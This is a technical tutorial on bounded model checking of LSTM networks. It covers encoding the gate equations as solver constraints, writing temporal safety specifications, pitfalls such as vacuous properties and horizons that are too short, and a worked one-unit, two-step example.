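# Bounded model checking of LSTM networks: turning the update equations into constraints for safety checks

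## What an LSTM computes and what bounded model checking asks

A long short-term memory network, or LSTM, is a neural network for sequences. It reads one input vector and produces an output at each time step, and it carries two vectors forward so its output can depend on inputs from many steps ago. Bounded model checking is a method from hardware verification for finding errors in systems that run step by step. An engineer picks a number of steps k, called the horizon, writes one logical formula describing every possible run of that length, adds the condition that an error occurs, and uses a program to search for a solution. For an LSTM, this search checks whether any allowed input sequence of length k makes the network violate a stated safety requirement.

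The question matters most where the output of an LSTM feeds a physical system. *Infinity-norm-based Input-to-State-Stable Long Short-Term Memory networks* (2025) models thermal systems with LSTMs and proves conditions under which the LSTMs are stable (roughly, the effect of the starting state dies out and bounded inputs keep the state bounded). In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) list trajectory prediction in autonomous systems among the uses of recurrent networks, which include LSTMs. They warn that errors in the prediction modules of self-driving cars can lead to high-impact failures. For example, the LSTM in an older paper, *LSTM based Preceding Vehicle Behaviour Prediction*, predicts the acceleration of a vehicle ahead that makes an aggressive lane change, so that adaptive cruise control can adjust in advance.

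### A recurrent network as a transition system

A feed-forward network maps one input vector to one output vector and keeps nothing afterwards. A recurrent network has a state. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, a set of lecture notes, treats it as an automaton with infinitely many states. The state is a vector h of n real numbers, a run starts from a given $h_0$, and one function δ produces each new state from the old state and the current input x:

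$$h_t = \delta(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

In the simplest design, the Elman network, δ multiplies the old state and the input by weight matrices, adds a constant vector (the bias), and applies a scalar activation function to every component. A further layer turns the state into an output. The weights are fixed after training, so δ is the same at every step, and the initial state and inputs completely determine the run. The unknowns in a safety check are therefore the inputs and, sometimes, the initial state.

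Because δ is the same at every step, we can make one copy of it per step. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) describes how this "unrolling" makes a recurrent network, over a finite number of steps, equivalent to a feed-forward network with one layer per step and the same parameters in every layer. Each number of steps gives a different feed-forward network, so a proof about the 20-step unrolling does not cover step 21.

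### The six equations

The state of an LSTM has two parts, the cell state $c_t$ and the hidden state $h_t$, each a vector of n real numbers. The hidden state is also the output. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, write one step as follows.

| Equation | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| $f_t = \sigma(W_f[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_f)$ | The forget gate sets the fraction of each old cell-state component that survives. |
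| $i_t = \sigma(W_i[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_i)$ | The input gate sets how much new content enters the cell state. |
| $\tilde c_t = \tanh(W_c[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_c)$ | The candidate is that new content, before the input gate scales it. |
| $o_t = \sigma(W_o[h_{t-1},x_t]+b_o)$ | The output gate sets how much of the cell state shows in the output. |
| $c_t = f_t\odot c_{t-1} + i_t\odot\tilde c_t$ | The cell update adds the surviving old content to the admitted new content. |
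| $h_t = o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$ | The hidden state is the squashed cell state, scaled by the output gate. |

Here $x_t$ is the input at step t, a vector of m numbers, and $[h_{t-1},x_t]$ is the previous hidden state stacked on top of $x_t$. Each W is a matrix with n rows and n + m columns, and each b is a vector of length n. The symbol ⊙ multiplies two vectors component by component. The sigmoid $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ lies strictly between 0 and 1, so it can act as a gate. The hyperbolic tangent, $\tanh(z)=(e^z-e^{-z})/(e^z+e^{-z})$, lies strictly between −1 and 1.

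For example, suppose a network with a single unit has an old cell state of 0.5, and the weighted sums inside the four brackets are 2 for the forget gate, 0 for the input gate, 1 for the candidate and 0 for the output gate. Then f ≈ 0.881, i = 0.5, c̃ ≈ 0.762 and o = 0.5. The new cell state is 0.881 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.762 ≈ 0.821, and the new hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.821) ≈ 0.338. Both numbers go into the next step.

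The ranges of the two functions keep every component of the hidden state between −1 and 1, whatever the inputs. In the cell state, the forget gate shrinks the old value at each step and the other term adds less than 1 in magnitude, so a component that starts at zero is smaller than t in magnitude after t steps. The ranges alone give no bound on the cell state that holds for all t.

### From circuits to one formula

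Bounded model checking grew out of model checking, which explores the reachable states of a system and checks each against a written requirement. The survey *Bounded Model Checking* (Biere, Cimatti and colleagues, 2003) traces the term "model checking" to Clarke and Emerson in the early 1980s. The first programs listed states one by one and could handle a few million. Later programs stored sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), a compact graph form of Boolean functions, and could handle 10²⁰ states or more before the diagrams outgrew the available memory.

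The way around this came from Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999), in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*. Instead of building the set of reachable states, they wrote down what a faulty run of length k would have to look like and let a solver search for one. Let I(s) mean that s is an initial state, T(s, s′) that the system can move from s to s′ in one step, and P(s) that s meets the requirement. For a requirement that must hold in every state, the formula is

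$$I(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}T(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=0}^{k}\neg P(s_i)$$

where ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not". In words: the run starts legally, each of its k steps is legal, and at least one of its states is bad. Any solution spells out a violating run, state by state.

The 2003 survey gives a small example in which two processes share a resource. A state consists of two bits, one per process, each equal to 1 while that process uses the resource. The system starts at 00 and should never reach 11. From 00 it can move to 01 or 10, and from either of those back to 00. The survey then adds a faulty transition from 10 to 11. With k = 2, the formula has the solution 00 → 10 → 11, which reaches the forbidden state. The formula has no solution with k = 1, because the only runs are 00 → 01 and 00 → 10, even though the system still contains the error.

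If the formula is unsatisfiable, no violation occurs within k steps, but one may still occur later. Steffen (2021), in *Specification and Verification of Parallel Systems*, considers the method closer to testing than to proof because a bounded search can refute a safety property but cannot, without additional arguments, establish it for runs of every length. In practice, engineers raise k one step at a time, so the first violation they find is a shortest one.

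The 1999 experiments show both the appeal and the limit of bounded model checking. On a 16-bit multiplier circuit, the better of two BDD-based checkers exceeded a gigabyte of memory at the ninth output bit, while a SAT-based tool called PROVE verified all sixteen bits in 1,066 seconds, using at most 5 megabytes. The comparison somewhat favors the SAT-based method, since Biere and colleagues chose examples on which BDDs were known to perform badly. For a circuit that controls access to a shared resource, they had no upper limit on the length of a counterexample and could report only that none of length 5 or 10 existed. With 15 cells, PROVE took 27 seconds for k = 5 and 1,992 seconds for k = 10. Still, according to the 2003 survey, most relevant companies had adopted the method within three years as a complement to BDDs, and it typically outperformed BDDs up to 60 or 80 cycles.

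Carrying the formula over to an LSTM takes little. The state is the pair $(c_t,h_t)$, the transition relation T is the six equations, and each step gets an input from an allowed set X:

$$I(c_0,h_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(x_t\in X\;\wedge\;T(c_{t-1},h_{t-1},x_t,c_t,h_t)\bigr)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}\neg P(h_t)$$

A circuit has finitely many states, so a bounded check with a large enough k covers every reachable state. This guarantee does not carry over to LSTMs, because their states are real-valued. Bollig proves that even for simple recurrent networks with ReLU hidden units, it is undecidable whether some input string, of any length, pushes the output over a threshold. Fixing k avoids that obstacle, but proofs for all lengths need a different kind of argument, such as an inductive invariant.

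### Why sampled sequences cannot replace the check

The obvious alternative to bounded model checking is to run the network on many input sequences and check whether any of them violates the safety property. This takes little computation, and any violation it finds is real, but it can't rule out violations on sequences that nobody tried. A network with three inputs and a horizon of 20 steps would have 10⁶⁰ possible input sequences even if each input could take only ten values at each step, and real inputs vary continuously.

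Random sampling does not help much with rare failures either. If one sequence in a hundred million violates the requirement, a million independent samples will miss every violation about 99 percent of the time. Inputs chosen by an adversary or produced by an unlucky stretch of road also don't follow the tester's distribution. The variables in the formula above range over all allowed sequences, so "no solution" also covers the sequences that were never tested. The 2003 survey still presents model checking as a complement to testing and simulation, which seems right for LSTMs as well, given how much harder their formulas are to solve.

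### Solvers, and what their answers are worth

Three kinds of solver come up repeatedly in this field.

A SAT solver takes a formula over true/false variables and either finds values that make it true or shows that none exist. SAT solvers were enough for checking circuits, whose states are bits. By 2003, they handled hundreds of thousands of variables.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver accepts formulas whose basic statements are about numbers, for example "x + 2y ≤ 3 or z > 1". Many SMT solvers pair a SAT engine, which picks a combination of statements to make true, with an arithmetic engine, which checks whether real numbers can satisfy that combination. Most handle linear arithmetic well. In *Verification of LSTM Neural Networks with Non-linear Activation Functions*, Moradkhani, Fibich and Fränzle (2023) needed a solver that also accepts functions such as the exponential,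 so they used iSAT to verify safety properties of LSTMs.

Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) is an optimization method in which all constraints are linear but some variables must be whole numbers. These variables, commonly restricted to 0 or 1, can encode choices. Hosseini and Lomuscio use MILP to check closed-loop agents, whose actions affect their later inputs. Their agents run ReLU recurrent networks, not LSTMs.

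A verifier is "sound" if every "safe" verdict it gives is correct for the mathematical model it checks. It is "complete" if, given enough time, it always answers "safe" or "violated" correctly for the given horizon. Soundness alone is a weak requirement, since a program that always answers "unknown" meets it. Many practical tools nonetheless guarantee only soundness. They replace a difficult function with a relaxation, a set of simpler constraints that admits every true behaviour and possibly some false ones. If the enlarged set of runs contains no violation, the network is safe up to k. Any violation it does contain may be spurious, meaning that the real network cannot produce it. Lin and colleagues make a similar division between exact methods, chiefly SMT and MILP, which are precise but scale poorly, and approximate methods, which scale better but are less precise.

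### ReLU networks and LSTMs

How hard the exact route is depends on the functions inside the network. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. It has two straight pieces, and a solver can treat them as two cases:

$$(z\ge 0\,\wedge\, y=z)\;\vee\;(z<0\,\wedge\, y=0)$$

MILP can express the same relation with a single 0/1 variable d. If z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·d and y ≤ z − l(1 − d) encode it exactly, forcing y = z when d = 1 and y = 0 when d = 0.

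A recurrent network whose only nonlinear functions are ReLUs is piecewise linear, and it remains so after unrolling. With n hidden units and k steps, there are nk on/off choices. If the specification is also linear, fixing all of these choices leaves only linear constraints, which linear programming can solve in polynomial time. But the number of combinations grows exponentially, and ten units over 20 steps already give 2²⁰⁰. Bollig shows that deciding whether suitable inputs exist for a given ReLU network is NP-complete. This makes a fast general algorithm unlikely, but a complete procedure exists because the number of cases is finite.

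An LSTM cannot be divided into a finite list of linear cases, because the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent are curved everywhere except at isolated points. In Lin and Hong's work on plain recurrent networks, splitting the input range of a ReLU at zero makes it exact on both sides, but the same split only tightens the approximation of a tanh or a sigmoid. Adding sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU to a full first-order language for specifying networks also makes deciding that language equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, whose decidability is unknown according to Bollig. This does not show that a bounded safety check is undecidable, since the check needs only a small part of that language to express whether a violating run exists, with no alternation of "for all" and "there exists". It does mean that the completeness argument for ReLU networks has no ready counterpart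 for LSTMs.

The update equations also multiply quantities that vary with the inputs, such as the forget gate and the old cell state in the cell update. The graph of a product uv is a saddle, curving upward along the line u = v and downward along u = −v, so a linear bound that is tight in one direction can be loose in the other. Lin and colleagues identify the products σ(x)·tanh(y) and σ(x)·y as the key challenge in verifying LSTMs.

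Over 20 steps, a ReLU recurrent network with ten hidden units contains 200 ReLUs, while an LSTM of the same size contains 600 sigmoids, 400 hyperbolic tangents and 600 products of variables. A horizon reached on a ReLU network is therefore poor evidence that the same horizon is feasible for an LSTM, even one with the same number of units.

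## Stating a safety specification over a finite sequence

Before writing any constraints, an engineer has to specify five things: the inputs allowed at each step, the network's starting state, the environment (if the network's outputs affect its later inputs), the property, and the horizon k. The solver's verdict holds only for that combination. For example, a verdict of "safe" for a network that has just been reset and receives clean sensor data for 20 steps does not apply to the same network after an hour of noisy data.

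### Allowed inputs

The narrowest input sets surround one recorded sequence. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, study networks (not LSTMs) that estimate the charge of a battery or the remaining life of a turbine engine. They consider four patterns of sensor noise, which can affect one input feature or all of them, at one time step or at every step. With three features and 20 steps, noise in one feature at one step makes one input value unknown, while noise in all features at every step makes 60 unknown. A proof for the 60-value case also covers the one-value case if the noise is no larger in the latter, but the reverse does not hold. Pal and colleagues call properties stated around one sequence local, and those that must hold over the whole input space global.

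Constraints can also link the steps. Liang, Liu and colleagues, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks*, checked whether a small ReLU recurrent network puts every increasing sequence of three inputs into its second class. The input set is x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ x₃, which is linear. The property failed, and only about 17 percent of the outputs satisfied it. A limit on how fast a sensor reading can change, |xₜ₊₁ − xₜ| ≤ r, works the same way and excludes many sequences that no real sensor would produce.

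In *LSTM Neural Networks*, Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019) require the class of input signals to match how operators run the plant. Their five-cell LSTM models a process that neutralizes acid, and its inputs are step signals that hold each level for 300 to 2,000 seconds. They drew 2,964 random runs of 2,000 steps each and computed a bound on the output. With confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶, at most 1 percent of runs drawn in the same way exceed the bound. This guarantee is statistical, so it depends on the distribution of the runs as well as on the input set. Bounded model checking needs only the input set, but a badly chosen set undermines its result just as much.

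### The initial state

Many verification papers set the network's initial state to zero, which is correct if the network resets before each sequence. If the network runs on a continuous stream, earlier inputs determine the state at the start of a window, so a check from zero covers only the first k steps after the reset.

Alternatively, the initial state can range over a set. Each component of an LSTM's hidden state always lies between −1 and 1, but the cell state needs a bound that depends on the weights. If the allowed inputs are bounded, the forget gate has a maximum F below 1, so |cₜ| < F·|cₜ₋₁| + 1 in each component. A cell state that starts at zero therefore stays below 1/(1 − F) in magnitude, which is 20 for F = 0.95. A "safe" verdict for the whole set covers every window of k steps in the stream. However, the set probably contains many states that the network never reaches, and a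 violation that starts from one of them is not a real failure.

Bonassi and colleagues drew each component of the initial state from the range −0.1 to 0.1. They trained their LSTM under a stability condition that makes the effect of the initial state fade over time. Even so, the wrong starting state caused errors at first, and the network matched the real process closely only after that. Over a short horizon, stability alone is therefore a poor reason to replace an unknown initial state with zero.

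### Open loop and closed loop

In an open-loop check, the inputs come from a fixed set and the network's outputs do not influence them. In a closed-loop check, an environment sits between output and next input. Let $s_t$ be the state of the environment, o the function that turns it into an observation, a the function that turns the hidden state into an action, and τ the function that gives the set of possible next states. One step is then

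$$x_t=o(s_{t-1}),\qquad (c_t,h_t)=\mathrm{LSTM}(c_{t-1},h_{t-1},x_t),\qquad s_t\in\tau(s_{t-1},a(h_t))$$

*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) uses this arrangement for ReLU recurrent networks, in an environment where each step has exactly one possible next state. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) also covers ReLU recurrent networks but allows several possible next states, for example in a simulated lunar lander subject to wind.

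Both groups need a piecewise-linear environment, so they approximate the trigonometric functions in the equations of motion with linear pieces. The verification result then applies to the approximated environment, and it holds for the original equations only if the model includes the approximation error, for example as a margin around each possible next state.

### Bounded operators and their negations

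Temporal logic has standard names for properties of sequences. Let C(t) and D(t) be linear inequalities about step t, such as "the angle at step t is at most 0.2". The four bounded operators in the table expand into "and" and "or" combinations of such inequalities, and the solver receives the negation of the resulting formula.

| Property | Expansion | Negation for the solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
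| C after k steps | $C(k)$ | $\neg C(k)$ |
| Always C within k | $\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}C(t)$ | $\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}\neg C(t)$ |
| Eventually C within k | $\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}C(t)$ | $\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\neg C(t)$ |
| C until D, within k | $\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(D(i)\wedge\bigwedge_{j=1}^{i-1}C(j)\bigr)$ | $\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\neg D(t)\;\vee\;\bigvee_{j=1}^{k-1}\bigl(\neg C(j)\wedge\bigwedge_{t=1}^{j}\neg D(t)\bigr)$ |

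"Until" suits a requirement such as "the lander stays nearly level (C) until it touches down (D), which happens within k steps". A run violates this requirement if D does not happen within k steps, or if C fails at some step j and D has not happened by step j.

Nesting the operators gives richer properties. In one multi-agent test, Hosseini and colleagues check the "eventually always" property that an agent eventually reaches a landmark and then stays at one. Liang and colleagues prove that for a fixed sequence length, every formula in their temporal logic describes a finite union of polyhedra (regions with flat faces). Temporal operators therefore add no new kind of arithmetic to a bounded check, though they can add many cases.

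Three details cause trouble in practice. Authors differ on whether step 0 counts, and Hosseini and colleagues expand "until" from step 0 but "always" from step 1. The negation of y ≤ 5 is the strict inequality y > 5, but linear optimizers usually accept only ≤ and ≥. Replacing y > 5 with y ≥ 5 keeps every violation and adds only runs that exactly touch the limit. The negation of an "and" is an "or", which forces the solver to consider cases. Akintunde and colleagues avoid this by allowing "or" but not "and" inside a constraint, so that each negation is a list of linear inequalities. A two-sided limit is an "and" of two inequalities, so it then takes two checks.

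### A forecast that must stay in a range

Suppose an LSTM estimates the charge of a battery at every step from m sensor readings. This is an open-loop problem, since the estimate does not change the readings. The engineer takes a recorded sequence x̂₁, …, x̂ₖ, allows each reading to be off by up to δ, and resets the network at the start. The estimate is a linear function of the hidden state, $y_t=w\cdot h_t+b$, and must stay between a lower limit $L_t$ and an upper limit $U_t$, for example within 0.05 of the estimate for the clean recording. The solver then looks for a solution of

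$$c_0=h_0=0\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert_\infty\le\delta\;\wedge\;T_t\bigr)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(y_t<L_t\,\vee\,y_t>U_t\bigr)$$

Here $T_t$ stands for the six LSTM equations at step t together with the output equation, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest absolute value among the components. With k = 20, the last part has 40 alternatives, and any one of them is enough for a violation.

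Pal and colleagues use the same kind of range for their networks but score it differently. Their main measure is the percentage of time steps at which the computed output range lies wholly inside the allowed range. Only a score of 100 percent amounts to "always within k". They also propose a softer score that gives credit for partial overlap. It may help in comparing two networks, but it doesn't prove safety at the steps where the overlap is partial. They suggest both scores as measures of global robustness, but the property is still local after averaging over the steps of one recording, because it covers only inputs near that recording.

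### A controller that must keep an angle below a limit

Akintunde and colleagues trained a ReLU recurrent network with 16 hidden units to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it with a force of −1 or 1 at each step. This is a closed-loop problem: each push changes the angle θ and the angular velocity ω that the network reads next. The pendulum starts with θ between 0 and π/64 and ω between 0 and 0.3, so it may lean slightly to the right and be moving further right. The network's memory starts at zero. To keep the angle within ε on both sides for k steps, the formula is

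$$0\le\theta_0\le\tfrac{\pi}{64}\;\wedge\;0\le\omega_0\le0.3\;\wedge\;h_0=0\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(N_t\wedge E_t\bigr)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(\theta_t>\varepsilon\,\vee\,\theta_t<-\varepsilon\bigr)$$

where $N_t$ contains the network's equations and its choice of force, and $E_t$ the motion of the pendulum. For an LSTM, $N_t$ would contain the six gate equations and the cell state would also start at zero. Only θ₀ and ω₀ are free, since they determine everything that follows.

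Akintunde and colleagues checked a weaker property, that θ > −ε after exactly n steps, for n up to 8. For n = 3 and ε = π/70 ≈ 0.045, their tool found a violation in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, the network pushes with −1 three times, and the angle ends at −0.046. Within the approximated environment, this is a real fault in the controller. But a "true" result would not show that the pendulum stays up, because it could topple to the right and still satisfy θ > −ε.

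The printed cart-pole specification of Hosseini and colleagues contains a similar slip. It sets only an upper limit on the pole's angle, and it gives the upright starting angle as π/2, although the stated range is −2π/15 to 2π/15. Even specialists can easily make such errors, though the problem here may be in the write-up rather than the experiment.

### A classifier whose label must survive small perturbations

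Lin and Hong check classifiers that read a whole sequence and then give one score $F_i$ per class. The problem is open loop. Every input may move by up to ε from its recorded value, at every step, and the correct class j must keep the highest score. Since the scores come at the end, this is an "after k steps" property. For an LSTM that starts from zero and computes its scores from $h_k$, the formula is

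$$c_0=h_0=0\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{t=1}^{k}\bigl(\lVert x_t-\hat x_t\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon\;\wedge\;T_t\bigr)\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i\neq j}F_i(h_k)\ge F_j(h_k)$$

With ten classes, the last part has nine alternatives. A tie counts as a violation because the property requires the score for class j to be strictly higher than the score for every other class.

Whether the property holds depends on the size of ε. For one of Liang and colleagues' ReLU networks with random weights, increases of up to 0.05 in one component of the third input never changed the label. With increases of up to 0.10, the property failed, and only 70.5 percent of the outputs kept the label. In another test on the same network, the property was violated even though 99.3 percent of the outputs kept the label.

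### What a bounded verdict implies for longer runs

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) gives an example network small enough to check by hand. It has one ReLU unit, which adds each input to its memory: vₜ = max(0, vₜ₋₁ + xₜ). Inputs lie between −3 and 3, the memory starts at zero, and the output vₜ must stay below 16. Each step adds at most 3, so the output cannot exceed 15 within five steps, and the check at k = 5 returns "safe". At k = 6, six inputs of 3 give an output of 18, which violates the limit.

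A bounded check can thus refute "always" but cannot establish it for all time, since k good steps leave step k + 1 open.

For "eventually", the reverse is true. If every run reaches the goal within k steps, that proves the unbounded property. But a run that has not reached the goal by step k may still reach it later, so refuting unbounded "eventually" requires a run that never reaches the goal, such as one that returns to an earlier state and can repeat the same loop forever. According to Hosseini and colleagues, a bounded check can prove "until" when D always arrives in time and refute it when C fails first.

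Unlike plain "eventually", "eventually within k" is a safety specification, because a finite run of k steps without reaching the goal violates it.

### Specifications that prove nothing

An unsatisfiable formula normally means that no allowed run breaks the property, but it can also mean that no allowed run exists. Hardware engineers call a property "vacuous" when it holds for a trivial reason like this. The standard example is "every request eventually receives a grant", which is true of any system in which nobody sends a request. *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* lists unsatisfiable constraints in the system as another cause of vacuity. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who estimate that typically 20 percent of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design and say that such passes always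 point to a real problem.

If the input constraints contradict each other, every property passes because no input satisfies them all. For example, one constraint might keep every scaled reading between 0 and 1, while another keeps a reading within 0.1 of a recorded value that is 1.3 because of a scaling mistake. Deleting the negated property and asking the solver for any run tests for this problem. An LSTM computes an output for every input, so in an open-loop problem an unsatisfiable result means that the input set or the initial set is empty, or that the encoding has a bug. In a closed loop, the environment model may also have states with no next state, and the check silently omits runs that enter them.

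*Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions* (2021) uses a related test, checking both a requirement and its negation over all inputs. If "every run satisfies P" and "every run violates P" both pass, there are no runs.

An "if … then …" property can hold vacuously even when runs exist. For example, "whenever the vehicle ahead brakes hard, the predicted acceleration is negative" holds for any network if the input set contains no hard braking. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) checks for such cases in properties of real-valued signals by replacing one inequality in the formula with "false". If the property still holds after "the predicted acceleration is negative" is replaced, it holds regardless of what the network predicts.

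An input set may allow some sequences but leave out others that occur in practice. To check for this, the engineer can take recordings that played no part in choosing the set, fix the inputs in the formula to their values, and leave out the negated property. The solver should find the run that the network computes. If it finds none, the set excludes a sequence that has already occurred. Passing this test does not show that the set covers the sequences that may occur in future, so rare conditions need separate thought.

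A bounded check can miss a failure if its horizon, k steps, is shorter than the delay before harm. In *LSTM Neural Networks*, one time step lasts 10 seconds and each input level lasts at least 300 seconds, so a 20-step check of that model would end before the input level first changes. In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation and its Application* (2019), bounded model checking of a feed-forward controller for a pendulum found a counterexample at step 51, which a horizon of 50 would have missed. One way to test a horizon is to plant a fault, for example by replacing the controller with one that always pushes the same way, and confirm that the check finds the resulting failure within k steps. The horizon should be well above the number of steps this failure takes to appear, since a subtle fault may take longer to cause harm than a crude one.

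A property that constrains only the network's output can hold even when the system is unsafe. Every component of an LSTM's hidden state lies between −1 and 1, so a proof that a steering command taken directly from it never exceeds 1 would succeed for any weights. Repeating the check with random weights exposes this kind of property. A harder case is an output limit that constrains the network but does not prevent the accident. For example, whether an aircraft's turn is safe depends on where both aircraft go next. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) therefore used closed-loop verification on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, and found them unsafe. To test an output property, the engineer can add a model of the environment and ask the solver for a run in which every output meets the property but the harm still occurs. If the solver finds one, the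 specification has to include the environment.

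## Writing the unrolled LSTM as a system of constraints

The previous section used $T_t$ as shorthand for the LSTM equations at step $t$. A solver needs those equations in smaller pieces because an equation such as $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$ combines tanh with a product, and solvers usually handle the two by different rules. The encoding therefore gives every intermediate result its own variable and every operation its own constraint.

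*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes the goal as a formula that captures the network's input–output relation precisely, or at least soundly. The encoding below is precise because its solutions are exactly the runs of the LSTM in real arithmetic. Relaxation methods start from the same constraints and loosen the nonlinear ones.

### One step, line by line

In the earlier table of LSTM equations, each gate had one matrix that multiplied the stacked vector $[h_{t-1},x_t]$. From here on, W means only the columns that multiply the input, and U means the columns that multiply the previous hidden state. The candidate is written g instead of c̃. The weighted sum that goes into a sigmoid or a hyperbolic tangent is called a pre-activation and written a.

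| Constraints for step t | Kind | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $a^f_t=W_fx_t+U_fh_{t-1}+b_f$, $\;a^i_t=W_ix_t+U_ih_{t-1}+b_i$, $\;a^g_t=W_gx_t+U_gh_{t-1}+b_g$, $\;a^o_t=W_ox_t+U_oh_{t-1}+b_o$ | linear | 4n |
| $f_t=\sigma(a^f_t)$, $\;i_t=\sigma(a^i_t)$, $\;g_t=\tanh(a^g_t)$, $\;o_t=\sigma(a^o_t)$ | one-variable nonlinear | 4n |
| $p_t=f_t\odot c_{t-1}$, $\;q_t=i_t\odot g_t$ | product | 2n |
| $c_t=p_t+q_t$ | linear | n |
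| $r_t=\tanh(c_t)$ | one-variable nonlinear | n |
| $h_t=o_t\odot r_t$ | product | n |

Each line defines one new vector of length n, so a step adds 13n variables and 13n equations. Of these equations, 5n apply a one-variable nonlinear function, 3n multiply two variables, and the remaining 5n are linear.

The step can also be divided differently. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ryou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces variables for the four pre-activations but leaves the activation functions inside the products, so that σ(a)·tanh(c) counts as a single function of two variables. This gives 8n variables and 3n nonlinear constraints per step, with each constraint harder to handle than a plain sigmoid or product. The longer version suits solvers that support only simple operations.

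### Linking the steps and counting the cost

The gates, products and inputs of earlier steps affect step t only through two vectors from step t − 1. The hidden state $h_{t-1}$ enters the four pre-activations, and the cell state $c_{t-1}$ is multiplied by the forget gate.

Because every step uses the same weights and biases, raising the horizon from k to k + 1 does not change the existing equations. It adds one block of 13n equations, one input vector, and one more alternative in the negated specification.

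With n = 32 units and k = 10 steps, the system has 4,160 variables, 1,600 one-variable nonlinear functions and 960 products. The plain recurrent network of Lin and Hong has only a pre-activation and a hidden state per unit, so the same n and k would give 640 variables and no products.

Few of the 4,160 variables are free, since the inputs and the initial state determine the rest. With three inputs per step and an initial state of zero, the solver searches over 30 numbers. The other variables let it derive the consequences of a partial choice.

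The linear rows also grow with n. Each step contains 4n(n + m) weights, or 4,480 for n = 32 and m = 3. Doubling n doubles the number of variables but nearly quadruples the number of weights.

### A one-unit network over two steps

The following network is small enough to encode by hand. It has one unit and one input, starts from zero, and uses

$$f=\sigma(2),\quad i=\sigma(2x),\quad g=\tanh(x+h_{\text{previous}}),\quad o=\sigma(1).$$

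The forget and output gates are constant because their weights are zero and only their biases, 2 and 1, remain. The input x lies between −1 and 1 at every step, and the specification is h ≤ 0.6. For horizon 2, the constraints outside the two steps are

$$c_0=0,\quad h_0=0,\quad -1\le x_1\le 1,\quad -1\le x_2\le 1,\quad (h_1>0.6\;\vee\;h_2>0.6).$$

The steps themselves contribute 26 equations. The table lists all of them, with the values that they take when both inputs are 1.

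| Step 1 | Value | Step 2 | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $a^f_1=2$ | 2 | $a^f_2=2$ | 2 |
| $a^i_1=2x_1$ | 2 | $a^i_2=2x_2$ | 2 |
| $a^g_1=x_1+h_0$ | 1 | $a^g_2=x_2+h_1$ | 1.428 |
| $a^o_1=1$ | 1 | $a^o_2=1$ | 1 |
| $f_1=\sigma(a^f_1)$ | 0.881 | $f_2=\sigma(a^f_2)$ | 0.881 |
| $i_1=\sigma(a^i_1)$ | 0.881 | $i_2=\sigma(a^i_2)$ | 0.881 |
| $g_1=\tanh(a^g_1)$ | 0.762 | $g_2=\tanh(a^g_2)$ | 0.891 |
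| $o_1=\sigma(a^o_1)$ | 0.731 | $o_2=\sigma(a^o_2)$ | 0.731 |
| $p_1=f_1c_0$ | 0 | $p_2=f_2c_1$ | 0.591 |
| $q_1=i_1g_1$ | 0.671 | $q_2=i_2g_2$ | 0.785 |
| $c_1=p_1+q_1$ | 0.671 | $c_2=p_2+q_2$ | 1.376 |
| $r_1=\tanh(c_1)$ | 0.586 | $r_2=\tanh(c_2)$ | 0.880 |
| $h_1=o_1r_1$ | 0.428 | $h_2=o_2r_2$ | 0.643 |

At horizon 1, only the left half of the table and the condition $h_1>0.6$ remain. The cell state is σ(2x₁)·tanh(x₁), which is negative when x₁ is negative. When x₁ is positive, both factors increase with x₁. The largest value of $h_1$ is therefore 0.428, as in the table. This is less than 0.6, so the formula is unsatisfiable.

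The formula has a solution at horizon 2, since $h_2$ reaches 0.643 at x = (1, 1). $h_2$ passes the limit because the forget gate keeps 88 percent of the first step's cell state. The second input alone could not have raised it that far.

A solver may return a different solution. Because the output gate is constant, h exceeds 0.6 exactly when c exceeds 1.159. With x₁ = 1, any x₂ above about 0.56 is enough, so the solver could also return (1, 0.7) as a counterexample.

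### Starting ranges for the variables

Many solvers need a finite range for each variable before they can start. Some search by splitting a box of possible values into smaller boxes, and methods that enclose a curve between straight lines need an interval over which to do so. The allowed inputs already have ranges, so only the ranges of the other variables have to be derived.

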